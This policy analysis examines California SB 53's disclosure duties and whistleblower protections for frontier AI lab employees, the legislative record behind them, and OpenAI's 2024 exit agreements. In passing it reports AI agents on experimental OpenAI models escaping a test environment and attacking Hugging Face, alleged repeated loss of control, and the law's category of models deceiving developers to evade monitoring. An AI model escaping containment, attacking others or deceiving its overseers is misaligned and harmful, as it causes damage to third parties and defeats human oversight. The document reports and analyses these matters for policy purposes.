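# The Evidence Behind California SB 53's Whistleblower Protections for AI Lab Employees

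## What does SB 53 protect, and what must companies disclose?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires AI companies to publish or report how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and bars them from silencing or punishing certain employees who report such a risk.

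The usual case for protecting employees rests on three sets of events from 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Several of OpenAI's safety staff also resigned. Whether these events justify SB 53's protections depends partly on what those protections cover and on how much companies must disclose even if no employee comes forward.

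SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. Newsom vetoed his broader first bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, subject to checks by the state.

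### Which companies and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data and many possible uses, like the models behind chatbots. It is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional obligations.

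Identifying which companies these are takes some guesswork, because SB 53 sets up no public register and companies rarely publish their computing totals. LawAI, a legal research group, counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, in its January 2026 analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. That count is nearly a year old, and JD Supra, a legal publisher, carried a projection that around 30 models would be above the threshold by 2027. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers that Wiener's bill regulates. Google and Anthropic easily pass the revenue test, so their status depends only on computing power. OpenAI is therefore the clear case, and the other two very probably qualify. The definitions may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues,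 2026) still lists the choice of companies among the design decisions facing California, and the state's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027.

Both halves of the law also depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

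- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include a cyberattack that a human directs with a model's help, whatever its size. A fall in share prices also does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold.

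### The disclosure duties

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | Before or at release |
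| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Send summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use of models | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
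| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; large ones also about compliance with their framework | Anyone | Always |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The company chooses the content, but once it publishes the framework, it must "implement" and "comply with" it, so breaking a promise in it violates state law. SB 53 does not require any particular test or forbid the release of a model that fails one.

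Incident reporting covers only four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The third is loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can occur before anyone suffers harm.

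Much of what companies hand over never reaches the public. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The ban on false statements does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

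Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce these duties, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still produce the transparency report and the incident reports, but they face no fine under that clause if they don't.

### The protections for employees

The law's whistleblower protections are in the California Labor Code, beginning with *§ 1107* (2026). The main protections apply to a "covered employee", which the law defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

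It is unclear how broadly the definition of a covered employee applies, and a court may have to decide. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss, and LawAI points out that anyone in information security is arguably responsible for addressing that risk. On a narrow reading, only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk would qualify. Neither reading covers contractors, whom AI companies often hire to probe models for dangerous behaviour, unless a court treats them as employees.

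Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk makes the company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, or that the company has violated SB 53's disclosure requirements. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one or the other, but does not have to be right.

The report must also go to one of four permitted recipients: the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

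Within those limits, a frontier developer may not retaliate or "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into a rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents the report. The word "contract" matters because the agreements that caused the 2024 dispute at OpenAI were contracts, and California's older whistleblower rule bans only a "rule, regulation, or policy". Section 1107.1(b) also fills this gap for reports that the older rule protects, by barring a frontier developer from entering into a contract that stops a covered employee from making them. Companies must tell covered employees about these rights through workplace notices or in writing every year.

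Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation still requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if their identity leaks and the company retaliates.

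If a dispute reaches court, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. This burden matters because an employer can nearly always find some other reason for a dismissal.

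The employee can also ask for an injunction while the case runs, for example to halt a dismissal. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, notes that employees can bring these claims themselves, but no private person can sue over the disclosure duties. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, so damages from a lawsuit would probably worry a large company more.

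Section 1107.2 repeats that lost equity value does not count as property damage. This rule concerns how to measure a catastrophe and does not address whether a company may cancel shares an employee has already earned.

### The older rule, and a danger that breaks no law

California protected whistleblowers long before SB 53. The general rule, § 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2026), covers every employee in every industry. Employees may take information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and they may testify before a public body holding an inquiry. They must have reasonable grounds to think that the information reveals "a violation of state or federal statute" or a breach of a local, state or federal regulation.

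So under the older rule, protection depends on whether someone has broken a law, not on the size of the danger. An employee who expects a product to kill thousands of people has no protection unless she can also point to a rule that the product breaks. A workplace notice at CSUDH, a California State University campus, describes an exception for unsafe working conditions, but it covers the safety of employees, not the public. The need to show a violation matters less in most industries, where safety regulations already forbid many of the worst hazards, but frontier AI has few such regulations. Most states also require a violation, though Sayidali and colleagues note that New York does not.

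Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer learns that a new model can give expert-level help in making a pathogen. The company has tested for this, summarised the results accurately in its transparency report, and decided to release the model anyway. Its framework leaves that decision to senior management, so the release breaks no law.

Section 1102.5 alone does not protect the engineer if she goes to the Attorney General, because she has no violation to report. Under section 1107.1, her protection depends on her job. If she assesses biological risks, she is very likely a covered employee and may report the danger as long as she has reasonable cause to think it catastrophic. If she works on the model's billing system and saw the test results by chance, she is probably not covered. Section 1107.1 does not protect even the risk assessor if she goes to a newspaper, or if the most she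 can reasonably foresee is 40 deaths and no major property damage.

If the framework had instead promised to hold back any model with this ability until certain safeguards were in place, and the company released it without them, the company would have violated SB 53. Both engineers could then report the violation to the Attorney General, because section 1107.1(j) preserves the right of employees outside the covered group to report breaches of the Act under section 1102.5. Whether the billing engineer has any protection therefore depends on what the company promised in its published framework, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

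### The information gap

An information gap exists when insiders know facts relevant to catastrophic risk that regulators and the public cannot learn from the company's disclosures. This can happen even when the company meets every disclosure duty, because a fact may fall outside the law's definitions or be left out of a summary. It can also happen when the company breaks a duty and nobody outside can tell.

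In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called that a mistake. The difficulty is that the statute makes loss of control reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury.

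California sued OpenAI in November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of the full set of incidents even under subpoena. If these allegations are accurate, people inside OpenAI know about dozens of relevant incidents that the Attorney General has been unable to examine. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

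SB 53's disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections could in principle substitute for each other. An employee's report would add nothing if companies honestly disclosed everything that mattered, and the state might hear about the worst dangers without quarterly summaries if employees could always speak safely and did. The legislature chose both, finding that "whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments to increase transparency", but it did not explain how much the state should rely on each.

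The disclosure duties and the employee protections can also support each other. An outsider who reads a transparency report usually can't tell whether the summary matches the test results, but the person who ran the tests can. LawAI therefore treats the employee protections as a way of enforcing the disclosure duties. The disclosure duties also support the protections, because each duty creates a new kind of violation that any employee can report under the older rule.

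When a danger breaks no law, any response depends on a covered employee's protected report, which may not lead to action. The report is exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General may share it with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when the company has done nothing illegal.

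## What evidence did California lawmakers have in front of them?

Before each vote on a bill, California legislators receive an analysis written by committee staff. In the analyses of SB 53, staff argued in general terms that AI employees need protection because they understand the technology, the state mostly does not, and the employees' contracts may keep them quiet. Staff relied very little on the events of 2024. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2025 and the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of September 2025, they did not mention OpenAI's exit agreements, the open letter, or the resignations.

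Lawmakers may still have known about all three. The exit agreements were national news in May 2024, and the letter is prominent in the record of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

### The letter in the record of the earlier bill

The open letter came out on 4 June 2024. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened *SB 1047* (2024), its briefing for members about to vote on that bill, with the letter's first paragraphs. The committee misdated the letter to 2 June and described the signatories as current and former OpenAI employees, although some came from Google DeepMind. The second mistake matters more because it makes a complaint about the industry look like a dispute inside one company.

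The committee quoted paragraphs from the letter about the risks of AI, up to human extinction, and companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. Staff then quoted the letter's phrase "weak obligations", which refers to companies' duties to share what they know, and presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen them. So the committee used a letter from employees mainly to argue for duties on companies, such as risk assessments and outside audits. It did not quote the letter's complaint about confidentiality agreements.

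SB 1047's whistleblower clause barred a developer from stopping employees from reporting violations of the bill to the Attorney General, or punishing them for it. The clause was worded more narrowly than SB 53's protections, but SB 1047 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an employee who reported a dangerous release would usually have been reporting a violation. SB 53 has no such ban, so it needs separate protection for reports of dangers that break no law.

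Wiener also promised the privacy committee that he would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the whistleblower protections. He made the promise two weeks after the letter, but the committee gave no reason for it, so a connection is plausible but unproven.

### The argument from technical knowledge

SB 53 began in 2025 as a much smaller bill with two parts, the whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate first passed it on 28 May, by 37 votes to none according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Senators voted on the employee protections without the company disclosure duties that now accompany them, because Wiener didn't add those duties until July.

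In April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff set out the reasons for protecting whistleblowers. They wrote that the technical complexity of foundation models creates "significant information asymmetry" between companies and everyone outside them, and that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate the models without inside information. They added that employees can recognise risks outsiders would miss, and that whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense" when a company's incentives favour growth, profit or competitive advantage over public welfare.

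This argument doesn't depend on whether OpenAI ever asked anyone to sign anything. If outsiders can't evaluate a model on their own, an employee's report has value. But the argument shows only that employees know more than the state, not how often companies stop them from speaking or whether those who stayed silent knew of anything catastrophic. The committee gave no cases, surveys or figures on either point. The only footnote in its analysis cites a newspaper article about the shortage of computing power at universities. Nobody submitted written opposition in time for the hearing.

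Staff of the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reused part of this passage for the Senate's final vote in September. They kept the phrase "last line of defense" and left out the paragraph on information asymmetry. They also changed "are crucial" to "can be crucial" in the statement about whistleblower protections.

The April analysis also quotes a letter from a coalition that included the bill's three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The coalition told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to learn of a serious danger, but their contracts might prevent them from reporting it. It wrote that companies generally offer or require non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements so broad that they often forbid nearly every disclosure the law does not explicitly protect.

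The coalition's letter comes close to describing OpenAI's exit agreements, which backed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company with a threat to vested equity. But the letter discussed companies "in general" and identified no actual agreement. It mentioned OpenAI only once, favourably, in a list of companies that already had internal processes for reporting concerns, alongside Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft.

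The coalition's other main point was that existing law does not protect reports of dangers that break no law, which is correct under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Its claim about contracts, however, concerns what companies do in practice, so it needs examples. OpenAI's agreements were the obvious example, but the coalition did not cite them.

The April draft did not address the problem with contracts that the coalition described. It used the older law's wording, barring a developer from making or enforcing a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented reports, and did not mention contracts.

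### What the Working Group wrote about whistleblowers

SB 53's disclosure duties come from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom's Working Group published on 17 June 2025. Supporters usually trace the whole bill to this report. The whistleblower clauses are older than the final version, though a draft was open for public comment in March.

Section 3.3 of the report covers whistleblowers, and both of the Assembly privacy committee's analyses quote its central passage. The Working Group relied on a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, including the United States and the European Union. These laws tend to apply only when an employee reports an appropriate kind of matter through an established procedure. Many of them require the matter to be a violation of law. The Working Group saw this as a gap, since a company could do something clearly risky and against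 its own policies without breaking any law. Its example was a company that releases a model without following its published safety policy.

The Working Group concluded from this that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports on a broader range of activities, and it pointed to the "good faith" standard used for reporting risks in cybersecurity. The section mentions the open letter in one sentence. The Working Group explains in footnote 6 that it deliberately left non-disclosure agreements aside.

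That footnote matters to anyone tracing SB 53 back to the 2024 events. Section 3.3 compares laws, and that comparison supports protecting employees who report dangers that break no law. It doesn't address whether AI companies silence their staff by contract, which was the issue the OpenAI agreements raised. The ban on such contracts must therefore have another origin. The most likely one in the committee analyses is the coalition's April letter, since it describes employees' contracts as an obstacle to reporting.

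Secure AI Project and its allies stated the Working Group's position more firmly than the Working Group had. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July, they wrote that the report "recommends strengthening whistleblower protections", though they also acknowledged that the report endorsed no specific legislation.

SB 53 follows the report only partly. It directly addresses the Working Group's example, because a large frontier developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law. But it applies the good faith standard only to the internal reporting channel, not to reports to the Attorney General.

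The Legislature also relies on the Working Group in its findings, the statements of fact at the start of the bill. In the July draft, it credits the group with "sound principles" and observes that companies' internal research can leave the public knowing much less than insiders. It also calls whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency, in a sentence that remains in the enacted law. None of the July findings names a company or describes an event from 2024. A later finding, quoted in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, calls timely reporting of critical safety incidents to the government "essential", but it refers to reports required of companies rather than disclosures by employees.

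The historical cases the privacy committee took from the Working Group came from other industries. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about lung cancer, and energy companies ran simulations that predicted lasting harm from their products. The committee used the tobacco case to justify transparency reports and the energy case to justify outside audits. It didn't connect either case to protecting employees.

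### Which committee examined the whistleblower clauses?

The privacy committee's July analysis is very detailed on risks, thresholds and audits, but on whistleblowers it includes only the quotation from the Working Group and a few sentences of analysis. Staff explained that the Assembly Judiciary Committee was responsible for considering the merits of the whistleblower provisions and had "thoroughly analyzed" them. They repeated this explanation in September.

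Both analyses mention Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the central figures of 2024, in a footnote. He left OpenAI that year, refused to sign its exit agreement and then signed the open letter. The committee cites him as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, to support a sentence about how soon human-level AI might arrive.

The bill came before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 1 July. The committee's *Agenda* (2025) listed it as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", and members approved it by 12 votes to none. If OpenAI's agreements came up formally anywhere, it was most likely in that committee's analysis or the testimony it heard. The agreements could therefore be in the record even though the other committees did not mention them.

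Letters from supporters are another possible source. The privacy committee listed the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, among the organisations that backed the bill in September. Both had good reason to bring up the events of 2024.

The Judiciary hearing took place before Wiener added the disclosure duties, and two months before the amendments that narrowed the whistleblower protections. After those amendments, the bill went to the privacy committee rather than back to Judiciary. The privacy committee held the last hearing on the narrowed protections on 11 September, the day before the Assembly voted, but regarded their merits as another committee's responsibility. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses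 on each side and two minutes for each witness.

### How the protections changed

The table compares the main whistleblower terms in three versions of the bill. The July column includes the changes Wiener agreed to at the 16 July hearing.

| Term | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer may not use to prevent a report | A rule, regulation or policy | A rule, regulation, policy or contract | Same as July |
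| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 people | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| What the employee may report | A critical risk, or false statements about managing it | A catastrophic risk, or any breach of the transparency rules | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or any breach of the transparency rules |
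| Which developers the ban covers | Those that spent at least $100 million on computing power for a model | Those above 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in revenue | All those above 10^26 operations |

The addition of contracts fits the events of 2024 best, since OpenAI's exit agreements were contracts. The new wording was in the bill by 8 July, and the privacy committee recorded it without explaining it. The change came after the April hearing, so the Assembly Judiciary Committee may have influenced it.

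Even so, the ban covers only part of what OpenAI's agreements did. A non-disparagement clause mainly prevents public criticism, but none of the three versions protects statements to the public or the press. They also don't expressly forbid companies from canceling vested equity, the threat that made OpenAI's agreements effective.

Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 widens the protection somewhat, but it has no visible connection with the 2024 events, in which nobody's case depended on a number of casualties. The privacy committee explained most of its July amendments under separate headings, but this one appears only in the marked-up text of the bill. The summary at the front of the same document still gives the figure as 100.

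The July draft protected individual contractors who worked on catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assessed such risk, or those firms' employees, from reporting to the authorities. In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that treating contractors as "employees" could cause legal confusion over their status. They suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors, so they accepted in that letter that contractors could have protection.

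The bill still covered contractors on 2 September, according to the Assembly's floor analysis. The amendments of 5 September removed them altogether and introduced the term "covered employee", which went further than the Chamber had asked in its letter. The privacy committee listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and told members that red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and outside auditors would have no protection. Senators received less information, as the Senate's final floor analysis refers to "a covered employee – as defined" without giving the definition.

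Dropping contractors from the law's protections does not bear directly on the 2024 cases, which involved employees. It does weaken the argument from technical knowledge, because an outside tester may understand a model's dangers better than most of the company's staff. The limit on which employees are covered is harder to reconcile with the sponsors' argument that "researchers and engineers" would be the first to notice a danger. The enacted law protects a researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law only if managing the relevant risks is part of the researcher's job.

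The new phrase "specific and substantial danger" also goes against the spirit of the open letter, whose signatories wanted to be able to raise concerns about uncertain risks. In July an employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, but now the employee must also be able to describe a particular danger of some size. The business groups still found the phrase too subjective, as part of their wider argument that existing law was enough.

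One of the September changes favoured employees. The revenue test no longer applies to the ban on silencing and retaliation, so the ban also covers a company with little income that trains a very large model.

Two of the cuts to the disclosure duties affect what employees can report. The July draft required developers to disclose any limits they placed on an outside evaluator's freedom to share its findings with the public or officials. This was the closest the bill came to making confidentiality terms public. The enacted law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

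The July draft also made loss of control over a model reportable if it damaged property, including intangible property. The September version requires death or bodily injury. Under the July wording, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' 2026 attack on Hugging Face, if the attack damaged property in the legal sense. If OpenAI had then failed to report it, any employee who knew of that failure would have had a violation to report.

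### What lawmakers and the press gave as reasons

Senator Wiener's public case for the bill changed as the bill grew. In April he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that innovation depends on bright people having resources and "the freedom to speak their minds". In a later press release, his office relied on the Working Group's report, AI companies' own accounts of worrying jumps in capability, and the companies' existing voluntary safety commitments. SB 53 would create a level playing field by turning those commitments into law. That is a good reason for disclosure duties, but it has less to do with protecting employees, who were not parties to the commitments.

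Journalists and advocates more readily connected the bill to earlier protests. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, CalMatters noted that AI researchers had called for whistleblower protections before. In 2026, Sayidali and colleagues recounted the open letter when they argued for a federal law. These accounts may well be right about why people supported the bill, but they don't show what the committees relied on when they wrote and voted on it.

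Nobody has publicly explained who wanted the late changes to the whistleblower clauses. Just after the bill passed, Wiener said he could not recall the details, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. When the newsroom asked which organisations and individuals had taken part, a spokesperson declined to answer. The newsroom then requested legislative records, but the Senate Rules Committee released only an archive of letters to other committees. The letters came from dozens of organisations and companies, and those opposed to the bill objected strongly to the early whistleblower drafts. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, but did not say which ones.

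Lawmakers also had no estimate of how many employees the clauses would help. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill as a whole. The Senate's final floor analysis describes the cost to the Labor Commissioner, who would handle retaliation complaints, as "unknown but potentially significant", depending on how many violations occurred.

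## What did OpenAI's exit agreements say, and what did they keep quiet?

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed the practice on 17 May. Piper's second report for the news site Vox, five days later, included the contracts, so the terms are now public. It is much harder to establish whether those terms stopped anyone from reporting a danger.

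### How refusing to sign put equity at risk

OpenAI employees often received most of their pay as profit participation units, a type of equity that entitles the holder to a share of future profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) is the contract for a holding company behind these units. Under the agreement, a quarter of a grant vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone who left after two years would therefore have earned half the grant and would lose the other half, which is normal at a start-up.

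Section 7.5(c) also put the earned half at risk. The company would cancel all of a former employee's units unless, within 60 days of leaving, they signed a general release of claims, which is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so employees who accepted the equity were agreeing to sign something that OpenAI could write later. The section did not mention disparagement or secrecy.

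OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day rule in an exit letter to an employee who resigned in 2024, but the release itself would become void unless the employee signed it within seven days. One employee asked for another week to review it, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed the signature within seven days. When a second employee asked for two more weeks, a representative said that not signing "could impact your equity", according to Vox.

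The release went well beyond a promise not to sue. Its main terms were:

- **Non-disparagement (section 14).** The employee must not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements.
- **Secrecy (section 10).** The employee must keep the terms confidential forever. Only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family may know them, and the employee is liable if one of these people tells anyone else.
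- **Confidential information (section 12).** The employee must not disclose proprietary information, including data, forecasts, policies and operational procedures, without written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer.
- **Penalties (section 11).** If the employee breaks these promises, OpenAI may claim damages, legal costs and the vested units.

In return, the employee only got to keep the units that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

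Piper read the non-disparagement clause as a lifelong ban on criticising the company, but the words "reasonably calculated to harm" allow a narrower reading, under which fair and factual criticism might be permitted. An employee who wanted to test that reading would have had to do so in private arbitration, where the loser normally paid both sides' legal fees.

OpenAI could also put pressure on employees by controlling when they could sell their units. The units don't trade on a stock exchange, so holders can normally sell them only in a tender offer, an occasional sale organised by the company. Vox reported that after one departing employee declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would still own the units but might have no way to sell them. Section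 7.9 of the 2023 agreement gave the company the power to do this by letting it decide who could take part in a tender offer. Other clauses let it remove a member whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be materially adverse to its interests, and then cancel that person's units.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 without signing the release. He wrote in an online comment that the equity he was giving up was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at about $1.7–2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

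Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He also said he still had confidentiality obligations from an agreement he signed when he joined. By refusing, he kept the freedom to give his opinion of OpenAI but gained no right to disclose what he had seen there.

AIWI recounts that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's first report. Before the end of May, he confirmed that he had kept his vested equity, according to Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Accounts that he "gave up" nearly $2 million describe the loss he expected when he made his decision. That expectation is still good evidence of how seriously he took the threat.

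Nobody knows how many people signed the agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 might have. Several people on the post's list of possible signatories in policy and safety jobs were later removed because they said they had never signed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz claimed that everyone signed until Kokotajlo refused. That may be an exaggeration, since the LessWrong post names three other former employees who either declined or never received the agreement.

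### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

After Piper's first report, an OpenAI spokesperson told her the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

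Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the assurance the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running the company. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

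No evidence has emerged that OpenAI ever took back vested units. But this is weak evidence about whether the threat worked, because a company has no reason to cancel the equity of people who sign. The record would look the same whether everyone obeyed the threat or the company never meant to carry it out.

The claim of ignorance is more doubtful. Altman's signature appears three times on the signature page of the 2023 equity agreement. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the exit letter, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap's name was on the release. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

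Altman signed a dense contract with a clause, about fifty pages in, that required only a release of claims but provided for cancelling the units of anyone who didn't sign. Altman said he hadn't known about the cancellation provision, and his signature doesn't prove that he read it. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an April 2025 court declaration, stating that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025). The declaration was part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor. This is one person's account, though Markov worked at OpenAI when the events took place.

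### How far the reversal went

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It was releasing most of them from the non-disparagement clause and removing the clause from its standard paperwork, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose clause was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Piper believed that this group included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic.

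Only five people had publicly confirmed receiving the release, so some observers doubted that it was as broad as OpenAI suggested. Piper replied in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had heard from many former employees who had received it, and knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and was left out, apart from those with mutual clauses. People who had signed earlier sometimes had to ask for it. One former employee suggested why so few had confirmed it publicly. The message released him from the non-disparagement clause, but he thought he still had to keep the agreement secret, so he asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it.

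The legal effect of the messages was less clear. In some, OpenAI said it was releasing the recipient, while in others it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI evaluation organisation METR, noted that the agreement allows changes only in a document signed by both sides.

OpenAI also kept its control over share sales. Piper urged it to promise that it would never exclude former employees from a tender offer for criticising the company or refusing to sign. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI expected this to continue. In December 2024 the investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from current and former staff. Fortune (2024) reported that current employees would have priority if too many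 people wanted to sell. That rule gave former employees a reason to worry about how the company might treat them in later sales, although it did not single out critics.

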